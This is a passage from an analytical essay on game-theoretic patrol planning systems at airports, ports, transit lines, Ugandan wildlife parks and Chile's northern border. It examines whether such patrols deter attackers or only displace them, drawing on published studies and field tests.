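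This formula leaves out the attacker's option of leaving the port alone, so in the model better patrols can neither deter an attack nor move it to another port. In an invented example, two targets are worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, who chooses the first with a probability of 82 percent. If better patrols lower both values by 2, the probability is still 82 percent, because both terms in the sum shrink by the same factor. If the attacker can also leave the port alone, an option worth 0, the attacker does so 4 percent of the time before the improvement and 45 percent of the time afterwards. This increase could be the main benefit of the patrols, or it could mean more attacks on the next port.

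Adding this option also requires choosing the defender's payoff when no attack happens. In the sample table, the Coast Guard gets 100 when someone attacks target 1 during the longer patrol, even though one such attack in four succeeds. If the Coast Guard gets 0 when the attacker stays away, the plan with the highest score would attract attacks to target 1. These payoffs work when an attack is certain, because only the differences between targets affect the plan, but anyone reusing them in a model with deterrence would have to change them first.

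A longer target list would let planners steer attackers between sites, as they do between A and B in the two-target game. To steer attackers between an airport and a railway station, the police would need payoff values for both.

### What terrorists did about metal detectors

The best-known evidence on whether terrorists switch targets concerns the metal detectors that US airports introduced in 1973. A 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after airports installed them. Another economist, Walter Enders, later looked at other attacks as well. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he found that terrorists had replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated operations, such as kidnappings.

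The main study is Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which uses quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of all types, to test whether the pattern shifted when governments introduced each of six policies. They concluded that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricade themselves in with hostages. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), Sandler, Enders and Cauley had also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds.

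If the one-for-one figure is right, and incidents are a fair proxy for attackers, the diversion share was close to one. In that case, the detectors reduced total harm only if the new attacks did less harm than the hijackings they replaced. Sandler has argued that substitute attacks can do more harm. In a US National Science Foundation story, he concludes that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

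The one-for-one figure is somewhat uncertain because the data include only five years before the detectors, and terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s. The fall in diplomatic incidents also shows that making one kind of attack harder can reduce another, much like a diffusion of benefits. The counts cover transnational terrorists, so they provide little evidence about hijackers with other motives, who may have had no reason to turn to kidnapping.

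Later reviews report the fall in hijackings with more confidence than the substitution. Public Safety Canada summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The review reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may also displace terrorists into other attacks, such as assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Like Landes's result, that grade covers only hijackings, so it would be the same even if every hijacker had switched to kidnapping.

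It is unclear how far the metal-detector studies apply to ARMOR. A metal detector checks every passenger, while a random checkpoint only raises the chance of getting caught, so the two may deter different people. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists. A patrol can do some of both, and an attacker it deters can move to another target, while one it arrests cannot. The metal-detector studies also concern changes of method, and don't show whether someone deterred from attacking LAX would try another airport. They are still a reason not to assume that every attacker who chooses "none" has given up on attacking.

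### Fare dodgers who buy a ticket

For TRUSTS, the hoped-for response to patrols is the purchase of a ticket. The Los Angeles trains had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers, and a consultant's report put the cost of fare evasion at $5.6 million a year. In the model, each rider knows the chance of an inspection and either buys a ticket or risks a fine, whichever costs less on average. With a ticket price *ρ*, a fine *τ* and an inspection probability *s*, the transit system collects

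min(*ρ*, *τs*)

from each rider on average. The planner maximises the total over all riders.

If a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100, riders buy tickets once the chance of inspection reaches 1.5 percent. More inspections on that route would then bring in no extra revenue, so the planner sends the officers elsewhere. Fines can never bring in more than honest riders would have paid, because anyone facing a larger expected fine would buy a ticket. Maximising revenue therefore avoids the problem with maximising apprehensions at a border, where deterring a crosser lowers the patrol's score.

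Revenue is still a poor measure of how many people obey the rules. If the chance of inspection is 1.4 percent, nobody buys a ticket, yet the system collects $1.40 a head in fines. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) simulated two patrol schedules on the Red Line, one that officers abandon after any delay and one that includes instructions for what to do next. When delays had a 5 percent probability, fare evasion under the first schedule rose from 11 to 74 percent of riders, but its revenue was still 73.5 percent of the second schedule's.

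TRUSTS also assumes that riders have already decided to travel and that each takes a fixed route at a fixed time, so they cannot wait for a train with fewer inspections or stay at home because they cannot afford the ticket. Fixed routes are a reasonable approximation for commuters, since a survey cited by Yin and colleagues found that more than 82 percent of riders used the system at least three days a week. Someone who walks home late at night to avoid a fare may suffer displaced harm, but this is usually much less than the harm from a terrorist attack that moves to another target.

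### What the field tests measured

The main trial of the fare patrols took place on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, two officers patrolled the 22-station Blue Line for up to two hours. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random ones on 10, without being told which was which. If they were delayed, a phone app gave them new instructions. They could also ask for a new schedule if they thought their location was unproductive.

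*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports that game-theoretic schedules led to 15.52 captures per half hour and random schedules to 9.55, a difference of about 60 percent. Captures included warnings, citations and arrests. Officers chose to leave a location on 8 of the 10 days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones, which suggests that they could tell the difference.

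This is good evidence that the schedules sent officers to places with more fare dodgers, but not that fewer people dodged fares. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues note that the trial was too short for riders to learn the pattern and respond. If riders had learned it, a perfect schedule would have produced no captures, because everyone would have bought a ticket. In a longer trial, fewer captures could mean that deterrence was working or that evaders had learned to avoid the officers. To tell which, someone would need to measure revenue or check tickets on trains the patrols didn't visit.

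Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues also tested schedules for other purposes on the Los Angeles trains. In a counterterrorism exercise, 80 officers guarded ten stations, first with schedules made by people and then with game-theoretic ones. Observers at the stations rated security higher under the game-theoretic schedules on 11 of 12 questions, but by then the officers had had three hours of practice. A crime-patrol test ran for two hours on each of two days and led to five citations and two arrests, but it had no other schedule for comparison.

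Police at LAX checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints varied, and Taylor and colleagues add that police ran only one a day before ARMOR and several afterwards, because their budget had grown. The extra checkpoints alone could explain much of the increase. Police also found guns at seven stops in January 2009, but the published list doesn't show that any of the people stopped had planned an attack.

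Simulations allowed a fairer comparison, but their results depended on the experts' payoffs being correct. With those payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR schedules scored 1.11 on average, compared with −1.47 for six teams sent to terminals at random. The Air Marshal Service ran its own evaluation of IRIS and told the designers only that the system had met its requirements.

The Coast Guard compared patrol records from before and after PROTECT. Before, crews had made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and they had not consistently favoured the most valuable targets. With PROTECT, no day had so few patrols, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. A team playing attackers linked to al-Qaeda also judged the patrols to be a better deterrent than before. The same team had given the boat crews better guidance, so PROTECT was not the only reason for the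 improvement. Crews also reported more illegal activity with PROTECT, having made no documented reports before it.

None of these tests measured what happened outside the protected site. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues admit that this choice may seem short-sighted, but argue that "institution-level security measures are designed to protect a single target". If ARMOR makes attackers go elsewhere, they write, it has successfully defended LAX. They also propose studying the question by giving attackers in the model a "stay home" option and targets besides LAX.

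By 2014, PROTECT had spread to New York and Los Angeles, and the Sheriff's Department was still evaluating TRUSTS. It is unclear whether any of the five systems is still in use.

### The designers' reply

The designers have a good explanation for the lack of outcome data. In *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security*, Tambe (2011) notes that there is very little data on real terrorist attacks and that attackers will not cooperate with an evaluation. Pita and colleagues add that switching off a security system for an experiment could leave people less safe. Tambe therefore asks only whether a system is better than the available alternatives. By that standard, the case for ARMOR is fairly strong, because the old checkpoint schedules repeated in a sequence that an observant attacker could learn.

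But the rarity of attacks is a weaker reason for leaving other places out of the payoffs. The experts had almost no outcome data for the LAX terminals either, yet they estimated the harm an attack on each one would do. They could have made a rough estimate for the pavement outside or the nearest other airport. The attacker's preferences would have been harder to judge, but the experts were already guessing those for the terminals.

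Airport police can reasonably argue that they are responsible only for their own site, since they have no authority over a railway station downtown. The argument is weaker for the TSA, because an attack that moves from one US airport to another is still the TSA's problem. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for research behind ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT, has responsibilities that extend to anywhere in the country a deterred attacker might go.

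## Wildlife patrols in Uganda

Wildlife parks have much better data than airports and ports on how people respond to patrols, because poachers set snares all year and rangers record the ones they find. Much of the research uses records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park (about 2,500 square kilometres) and Murchison Falls National Park (about 5,000). People hunt in both parks, some for ivory and some for meat to eat at home.

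The main planning system is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. Its designers include Milind Tambe, who also worked on the airport and port systems. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), Xu, Gholami and colleagues describe a version they tested in Murchison Falls and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary.

### From ranger records to patrol routes

Rangers carry GPS trackers and note any snares, cartridges, carcasses or poachers they find. PAWS divides the park into cells of one square kilometre and the year into quarters. It joins up the GPS points, which are usually half an hour apart, to estimate how many kilometres rangers walked in each cell. It then records whether rangers found signs of poaching in each cell that quarter. PAWS also uses the amount of patrolling in the cell in the previous quarter, and fixed features such as its slope, animals and distance from roads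 and villages.

When rangers record poaching in a cell, the record is reliable, but when they record none, they may have missed a well-hidden snare. PAWS therefore trains several models, each on all the records of poaching but only on those records of no poaching that come from cells where rangers walked at least a certain distance. This minimum distance differs from model to model. PAWS combines the models' predictions into a map of how likely rangers are to find poaching in each cell if they walk a given distance there. In tests on past data from the Ugandan parks, the best models ranked a cell with recorded poaching above a cell without it about 70 percent of the time.

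The last step turns the map into routes. Each patrol starts and ends at a ranger post and needs time to cross each cell on the way. The solver chooses the routes that maximise

Σᵥ Pr(poaching in cell *v*) × Pr(rangers detect it, if there is poaching in *v*).

This is the expected number of cells in which rangers detect poaching. A cautious version gives less weight to cells where the prediction is uncertain.

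Xu and colleagues report that this caution increases the detection of snares by 30 percent on average, but they didn't measure this in the field. They scored both plans on the cautious objective, so the plan designed for that objective was almost certain to do at least as well as the other. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, similarly report an improvement of up to 150 percent in "predicted attacks detected".

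### Detections, snares and animals

The 2019 paper describes the ultimate goal as removing as many snares as possible, and equates each snare with an animal's life. However, its formula scores a cell by the chance of finding any snares there, regardless of how many there are. Suppose rangers have an 80 percent chance of finding a single snare in one cell and a 40 percent chance of finding ten snares in another. The formula ranks the first cell higher, although a patrol in the second would remove five times as many snares on average. It also gives a snare set for an elephant the same weight as one set for a warthog.

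Counting detections has the same problem as counting apprehensions at a border, because a patrol that scares poachers away finds less. The problem may be mild within a single quarter, since predicted detections in Murchison Falls generally rise with patrol effort. But if poachers respond to the previous quarter's patrols, a planner that works one quarter at a time does not count scaring them away as a benefit.

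The conflict may be mild within a single quarter, since predicted detections in Murchison Falls generally rise with patrol effort. But if poachers respond to last quarter's patrols, planning one quarter at a time does not count the benefit of deterring them.

The model also rules out displacement by putting one potential poacher in each cell, who decides whether to set snares based on the coverage there. This poacher can give up but can't move to another cell, so the diversion share is zero. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption for a tiger habitat in China, where a single poacher always picks the most attractive target and never stays at home. *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) lets each poacher stay at home with some fixed probability, but patrols don't change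 that probability, so they can only displace poaching, not reduce it. A park can't use any of these models to estimate how many poachers give up, because each model assumes the answer.

### What the field tests found

In the first field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, each about nine square kilometres, that a PAWS prediction model had picked out. Kar, Ford and colleagues report in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that the rangers made 25 findings, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around the same areas from 2003 to 2015. The findings included a dead elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set.

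The tenfold increase came mostly from signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, which made up 19 of the 25 findings. Without them, the comparison is 6 findings against about 2. Rangers had also rarely patrolled these areas before, which would have kept the earlier average low. There was no control group, and Xu and colleagues later called the results inconclusive.

An eight-month test in the same park sent rangers to 27 areas with high or low predicted threat. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones. The tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok added a medium category, and the researchers didn't tell the rangers how each area was rated.

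| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching found | Kilometres per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 (33%) | 4.0 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 (24%) | 1.5 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1.3 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 (47%) | 5.5 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 (21%) | 2.5 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 (8%) | 3.5 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 |
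| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 (0%) | 2.3 |

The last column, calculated from the published totals, weakens the first Murchison Falls result. Rangers walked three times as far in each high-risk cell as in each low-risk one, so they had more chance of finding poaching there. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching in fewer high-risk cells than low-risk ones, but this comparison is biased against heavily patrolled cells because each cell counts only once, however often rangers find poaching in it. The Srepok result is much stronger because rangers patrolled high-risk and low-risk cells about equally. In a second trial there, in February and March 2019, rangers also found the most poaching in the high-risk cells.

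Rangers in Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual two or three hundred. Some of the increase may have been due to staffing, since the park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

Together, these tests are good evidence that PAWS can identify where poaching is more common. They don't show whether poaching fell afterwards or moved elsewhere. Researchers have gone back to the ranger records to study those questions.

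### Whether past patrols put poachers off

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, used records from both Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016, again in cells of one square kilometre. They modelled the chance that rangers detect poaching in cell *i* as

Pr(detection) = logistic(*a*ᵢ + β × current effort + γ × past effort).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model estimates a separate *a*ᵢ for every cell, which is the cell's lasting attractiveness to poachers. Current effort is in the formula because rangers who walk further find more. If γ is negative, rangers find less in a cell they patrolled heavily before, for the same current effort.

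The researchers also ran a version that replaced past patrol effort with past detections, reasoning that poachers rarely see rangers but do notice when a snare is missing. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park, 2,063 were of poaching and only 111 were of poachers in person.

| Past period, current period | Current effort | Past effort | Past detections |
|---|---|---|---|
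| Month, month | 1.074 | −0.165 | −0.135 |
| Quarter, quarter | 0.685 | −0.077 | −0.097 |
| Year, month | 1.061 | −0.217 | −0.307 |
| Year, quarter | 0.676 | −0.042 | −0.186 |
| Year, year | 2.159 | −0.306 | −0.516 |

Every estimate for past patrolling is negative. In the quarterly row, about 1.4 extra kilometres of patrolling last quarter cut the odds of a detection this quarter by 7 percent, while 1.6 extra kilometres this quarter double them. The paper concludes that removing snares deters poachers more than walking does, which fits every row except the monthly one.

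The Murchison Falls results add little evidence for the finding. All three published rows for past effort nearly match rows for Queen Elizabeth, sometimes to the third decimal place, even where the time periods differ. The paper doesn't explain the match, which would be a strange coincidence in parks with very different rates of recorded poaching. Until the match is explained, it is safer to treat the finding as coming from one park.

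An estimate can also be negative without deterrence. A snare can stay in the ground for months, so a patrol that removes it leaves less for the next patrol to find, even if the poacher hasn't noticed. The estimates for past detections are also biased downward, because the model estimates each cell's attractiveness from the same data. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in one year out of seven, purely by chance. The year after the find is empty, while one of the empty years is followed by a find, so the find appears to have prevented poaching. This bias is largest when there are few periods, and the yearly row has the largest estimates.

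Other evidence for deterrence is mixed. The 2020 paper cites a survey in which Ugandan villagers said more law enforcement would be the best way to deter them from poaching. In *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022) used data from 7,082 patrols in four parks in Africa and Southeast Asia to compare changes in patrol effort with later changes in what rangers found per unit of effort. More patrolling was followed by less snaring in one park and fewer people in two. The researchers could not tell whether the patrols had reduced the pressure on wildlife or moved it elsewhere.

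### Poaching in the next cell

To look for displacement, Xu and colleagues added past detections in the surrounding cells to the 2020 model. They used 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 windows centred on each cell, which take in 8, 24 and 48 neighbouring cells. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) reported the same analysis with past patrol effort in the neighbouring cells. Both analyses used data from Queen Elizabeth.

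| Window | Past detections nearby (2020) | Past patrol effort nearby (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| 5×5 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
| 7×7 | 0.562 | 0.518 |

All six estimates are positive, and both papers conclude that patrols push poachers into nearby cells. The 2020 paper describes the effect as strongest in the 3×3 window, but the largest estimate in its table is for the 7×7 window. The effect of a single detection could still be strongest in the 3×3 window, because the researchers scaled their inputs by how much they vary, and a total over the 48 surrounding cells in the 7×7 window varies more than a total over the 8 in the 3×3 window. The paper doesn't calculate the effect of a single detection.

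A more serious objection is that nearby detections are evidence that poachers are already in the area. A group of poachers may work along a river for several months, or follow a herd. Rangers find their snares in one cell in spring and in the next cell in summer, and the model gives a positive estimate even though no patrol made anyone move. The attractiveness term doesn't remove this problem, because it is fixed for the whole period and can't account for a group that moves.

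The size of the estimates also suggests that something other than displacement is involved. In the 3×3 model, a typical variation in a cell's own past detections lowers its score inside the logistic function by 0.098, while a typical variation in the total for its eight neighbours raises it by 0.399. The total for eight cells can vary at most eight times as much as the count for one cell. An extra detection in one cell must therefore raise its eight neighbours' scores, in total, by at least four times as much as it lowers that cell's own score.

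If the cells are about equally attractive, the estimates imply that at least four poachers turn up next door for every one who leaves a cell, but a diversion share can't be more than one. The cells differ a lot, so the figure of four is rough, and clusters of poaching may also hide some of the deterrence within the cell. Even so, the estimates don't measure how many poachers moved.

Patrol effort is a better variable to test than detections because a patrol isn't itself a sign of poaching, although rangers tend to go where they expect to find it. It is unclear whether the 2021 table uses patrol effort. Its estimates for the cell's own past are −0.098, −0.097 and −0.097, almost the same as in the 2020 model of past detections. Elsewhere, the same paper gives estimates for past effort of −0.077 by quarter and −0.165 by month. If the table still uses detections, it doesn't provide a second test.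 The paper also reports statistical significance only for the cell's own current and past effort.

Displacement between neighbouring cells remains plausible, because a poacher who loses snares in one place can easily set more a kilometre away. A park could measure it by choosing at random which cells get extra patrols, then searching the surrounding cells and similar distant cells equally thoroughly and comparing the results. Random selection would keep the choice of cells from depending on where poachers already cluster.

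The amount of displacement matters for planning because the 2021 paper builds its neighbour effect into a simulated park. A planner that overestimates displacement may withhold useful patrols because it predicts that they would increase harm in neighbouring areas.

### What rangers miss

The 2020 and 2021 papers both say that rangers remove an estimated 10 percent of snares, citing *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?* (Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda. In that study, 10 percent is the chance that one patrol finds any sign of poaching in a cell of about a square kilometre, given that poachers use the cell that year. With the park's average of about 11 visits a year, the chance of at least one find is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69 percent. The study doesn't estimate what share of snares rangers remove.

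When the detection rate is this low, recorded poaching can rise while actual poaching falls. Rangers in Nyungwe recorded 2,759 poaching threats in 2006 and 9,473 in 2015. But they were patrolling more, and their chance of finding poaching on each visit had roughly doubled. After allowing for this, Moore and colleagues estimated that the share of cells with poaching had fallen from 69 percent in 2006 to 58 percent in 2016.

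They did this with an occupancy model, which ecologists developed for animals that are hard to spot. It treats the presence of poaching as a hidden fact and each visit as a separate chance to discover it. If *r* is the chance that poachers use a cell and *p* is the chance of finding signs of them on one visit, then the chance of finding nothing in *J* visits is

(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)ᴶ.

Suppose *r* is 50 percent and *p* is 10 percent. After three empty visits there is still a 42 percent chance that poachers use the cell, so a planner who marks it as safe at that point is far too confident. After 11 empty visits the chance is 24 percent.

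In Nyungwe, poaching disappeared each year from 7 percent of affected cells that rangers didn't patrol. The occupancy model estimates 20 percent for cells with 20 visits and 57 percent for cells with 50. Xu and colleagues object that this analysis doesn't control for current patrol effort. Counting every visit in the occupancy model addresses much of that objection, but the model doesn't include how far the rangers walked on each visit. The number of patrols had no discernible effect on whether poaching appeared in cells where it had been absent the year before. The study didn't test whether poachers who left one cell moved to another.

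Poor detection makes displacement especially hard to see, because poachers who avoid rangers go where rangers are less likely to find their snares. If ten poachers move from a cell where rangers would find half of them to one where rangers would find one in ten, recorded poaching falls from five cases to one, although none of them has stopped poaching. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR points out that parks often use detected crimes to decide where to send patrols, even though patrols are unlikely to record every crime. A planner using those records could easily overlook the second cell.

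Newer prediction models deal with part of this. For both Ugandan parks, *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models whether poaching occurs separately from whether it is detected, and lets information pass between neighbouring cells. On a standard measure of accuracy for rare events, its model averages 0.411 in Murchison Falls, compared with 0.384 for the next best method. These scores measure how well the model predicts poaching, not how much of it patrols prevent or move. The paper says earlier work had established displacement, citing Dancer and colleagues among others, although that study had left the question open.

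### When it matters that a snare has moved

If a snare moves from one cell to another with the same animals and the same chance of discovery, the park gains nothing. Xu and colleagues argue that displacement still doesn't make patrols futile. Rangers could use extra patrols to protect a particular area, such as one with "exceptionally valuable animal habitat". Patrols also remove snares wherever they go, regardless of how poachers respond.

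Whether displacing snares saves animals depends on where the patrols are, as with the city and desert routes at the border. If a snare near a waterhole kills four animals a year and a snare elsewhere kills one, pushing snares away from the waterhole saves animals even if poachers reset them all elsewhere. Pushing snares out of the other area kills more animals overall if more than a quarter of them end up at the waterhole. PAWS as described in 2019 would not account for this difference, because its objective gives every cell the same value.

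The 2021 paper uses a better objective for its simulated park, the total number of animals left at the end of the planning period. A snare moved to another cell still kills animals there, so the planner has a reason to account for where snares go. The paper combines this objective with minimax regret, a method for handling uncertainty about poachers.

Neither objective includes poaching that moves outside the park. According to the 2020 paper, poachers would ideally leave the park completely and stop hunting. But a poacher who moves their snares from Queen Elizabeth to nearby land has left the park but not stopped hunting, and the park's records would look the same if they had quit. Park managers do sometimes consider threats outside their own park. When illegal logging surged in a park near Srepok, rangers from Srepok went to help.

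Neither objective includes the people who live around the parks. Moore and colleagues note that some poachers hunt for meat in poor communities that have no other affordable source of protein. Some of the rangers' finds in the first Queen Elizabeth test, such as racks for roasting fish and signs of plant harvesting, also look more like subsistence than organised crime. A family that stops hunting because of patrols may eat less, and a hunter who walks deeper into the park may run into more dangerous animals. Both would be harms from a patrol that the formula scores as a success or ignores.

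Involving local people in patrol schemes can create new risks. Huang and colleagues plan patrols around tips from villagers who know the poachers, and consider what happens if poachers learn that there are informants. Their model includes the resulting loss to the park but not the possible harm to the informant.

Nyungwe has tried employing former poachers to patrol with the rangers. Moore and colleagues report that, according to preliminary results, these patrols detected more poaching and gave the men another source of income. In a security game, a job raises the value of not poaching, so it could reduce poaching without displacing it to a neighbouring cell. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether such schemes work.

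## Border patrols in northern Chile

Carabineros, Chile's national police, have too few officers to watch the high desert along the country's northern border. Like the rangers in Uganda, they have records of what earlier patrols found. They took the problem to researchers in Chile and Belgium, who built software that uses a security game to choose where to post night watches. Casorran Amilburu (2017) describes the software in a doctoral thesis, and a second thesis, *Addressing problem size in Stackelberg security games* (2017), uses the same border as a case study.

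The game has three types of attacker: drug traffickers, contraband smugglers and people who enter the country illegally. The Klíma models count apprehensions, but this game assigns a loss to every successful crossing.

Once a week, officers from each pair of neighbouring precincts jointly keep watch from a vantage point in one of the two, using night-vision goggles and heat sensors. The watch lasts from ten at night until four in the morning, and the software chooses the vantage point and the night. In the model, attackers of each type learn the pattern, then pick the vantage point and day of the week that suit them best. They cannot choose not to attack, so the diversion share is one, as in the standard game.

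Most of the technical work went into deciding which precincts to pair. In the designers' tests, a program that lists every possible plan could handle fewer than a dozen precincts, while their own method handled about twenty. In practice, Carabineros fix the pairs at the start of each month, which leaves one small game to solve for each pair.

### From arrest records to payoffs

The designers used arrests that Carabineros made in the region between 1999 and 2013 to calculate the payoffs. They first mapped the area that officers can see from each vantage point. They then assumed that journeys begin in cities across the border and end at arrest sites inside Chile. To keep the numbers manageable, they grouped nearby arrest sites into clusters, six for each type of crime in their base case. The weight of a cluster, *b*(*f*), is the number of arrest sites in it.

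A route runs from a city *s*, through the area around vantage point *j*, to a cluster *f*. Its attractiveness is

*U* = kilometres of road in the area around *j* / (distance from *s* to *j* + distance from *j* to *f*).

People should therefore prefer places with many roads and a short journey. A logit, the same kind of formula as in the border example, divides each cluster's arrests among the routes that lead to it:

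*x*(*s*,*j*,*f*,*k*) = *b*(*f*) × exp(λ*U*) / Σ exp(λ*U*),

where the sum covers every city and vantage point. Adding up the routes through *j* gives *x*(*j*,*k*), the estimated flow of crime type *k* at that point. The parameter λ does the same job as β did earlier, so a higher value sends more people to the most attractive points. The flows for each type add up to the number of past arrests, which means the formula spreads known arrests along the border. It does not estimate how many people got through.

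Each payoff is a flow multiplied by a sum of money.

| At vantage point *j* | Offender of type *k* | Carabineros |
|---|---|---|
| No watch | *x*(*j*,*k*) × AG(*k*) | −*x*(*j*,*k*) × AG(*k*) |
| Watch present | −*x*(*j*,*k*) × OC(*k*) | 0 |

AG is the offender's average gain from the crime, and OC is the opportunity cost of getting caught. A capture is worth 0 to Carabineros, so the planner has no reason to draw people to the border to arrest them. If the designers added an outside option, they could sensibly score a night without attempts as 0 too.

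The top row is harder to defend because it makes the state's loss equal to the offender's gain. That is reasonable for contraband, where a smuggler's profit may come largely from unpaid import taxes. But when someone crosses the border to find work, the model counts their wage as an equal loss to Chile, as if nobody in Chile benefited from the work.

The designers took their amounts from three public sources: a United Nations study of the cost of crime in Santiago, a customs page on import taxes and a minimum-wage law. Carabineros then checked that the amounts were realistic. The designers don't state which amount came from which source. The wage law, for example, could have supplied either the gain from illegal entry or the earnings someone loses by being caught.

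### A valley and a plateau

In an example with invented distances, one vantage point overlooks a valley with 10 kilometres of road and the other a high plateau with 6. The journey is 200 kilometres either way, so *U* is 0.05 for the valley and 0.03 for the plateau. With λ at 50, the designers' base value, the logit assigns 73% of past arrests to the valley and 27% to the plateau.

Suppose a crosser gains 3 from a successful entry and loses 1 if caught. If the patrol spends a share *c* of its nights in the valley and the rest on the plateau, a crosser expects 73(3 − 4*c*) in the valley and 27(4*c* − 1) on the plateau. These payoffs are equal when *c* is about 61.5 percent.

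| Nights in the valley | Crosser expects in the valley | Crosser expects on the plateau | Crosser chooses | Carabineros expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73 | 27 | Valley | −109.5 |
| 61% | 40.9 | 38.9 | Valley | −85.4 |
| 62% | 38.0 | 40.0 | Plateau | −50.2 |
| 100% | −73 | 81 | Plateau | −81 |

The best plan spends just enough time in the valley to send people over the plateau. This does not depend on the particular numbers. If a crosser expects the same payoff *a* at several points, Carabineros' expected loss at any one of them is

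AG × (*a* + *x* × OC) / (AG + OC).

The loss is smallest where the flow *x* is smallest, so among equally tempting points, the solution steers the attacker to the one with the least estimated traffic. Because of how traffic is estimated, that point has few roads or is remote. With three types of attacker and only one watch, the planner cannot steer each type this precisely, but the planner's payoffs are still better when any of them chooses a low-traffic point.

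The loss on the plateau appears small because the model multiplies it by 27, the traffic it estimated there before anyone responded to the watch. If all 100 people move to the plateau, 62 of them get through. If they all stay in the valley under the 61 percent plan, 39 do. The model therefore rates the plan that lets more people through as the better one, although Carabineros presumably wanted fewer to get through.

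The payoffs also have no term for injury or death. If crossing the plateau is twenty times as dangerous as crossing the valley, moving everyone there multiplies expected deaths by twenty, while Carabineros' score improves from −85.4 to −50.2.

The designers mention altitude, shelter and distance to the nearest settlement only as factors that could make the attractiveness formula more realistic in future. People probably avoid high, exposed routes, so including these factors would improve the predictions, but it could make the plan worse. Suppose the new information cuts the plateau's estimated flow from 27 to 10 and raises the valley's to 90. The watch then spends 70 percent of its nights in the valley, and crossers still end up on the plateau. Carabineros' expected loss nevertheless falls to 21, because the state appears to lose less when people cross in more forbidding places.

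A commander could correct for this by hand. The software lets users require or forbid a watch at a given place or on a given day. Users can also edit the payoffs, although the designers discourage this. But the software does not warn them when a plan sends people somewhere dangerous.

### What the arrest records leave out

The flows omit people the police never arrested. If Carabineros made most of their arrests along one highway, the clusters will lie along that highway, and the formula will assign watches to the vantage points that lead to it. Users can upload new arrests and recalculate the payoffs, so each round of patrols can influence the next. The designers suggest giving recent arrests more weight, which would help the software keep up with changes on the border but would also strengthen this feedback.

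Two tests measured how much the plan depends on modelling choices, using five pairs of precincts and twenty vantage points. Changing the number of clusters by up to three made little difference to coverage, while changing λ by up to half made more. Both tests concern the prediction of where people cross, and neither varies the loss assigned to a crossing.

The game also assumes that offenders keep to one type of crime. The planner enters a fixed probability for each type, so a people smuggler in the game cannot switch to contraband. The Subsecretaría de Seguridad Pública's *Informe sobre evaluación del despliegue de la fuerza en frontera* (2026), a Chilean government report on the military deployment at the border, records that offences linked to migrant smuggling have fallen in the north since 2023, while contraband and weapons offences have risen. It calls this a possible adaptation to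 the new controls, which may mean that offenders are switching crimes.

The game also leaves out changes in the time of day, because it lets attackers choose the day of the week but not the hour. In April 2025 the mayor of Colchane, a small town on the Bolivian border, said that migrants look for different times to cross, according to La Estrella de Iquique's *Colchaninos alertan sobre nuevos pasos no habilitados de migrantes irregulares* (2025).

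### Whether Carabineros used it

The researchers gave Carabineros working software for a set of precincts in Arica y Parinacota, Chile's northernmost region. In 2017 they planned to evaluate it after deployment by comparing crime figures from before and after, and by asking Carabineros' own experts to judge it.

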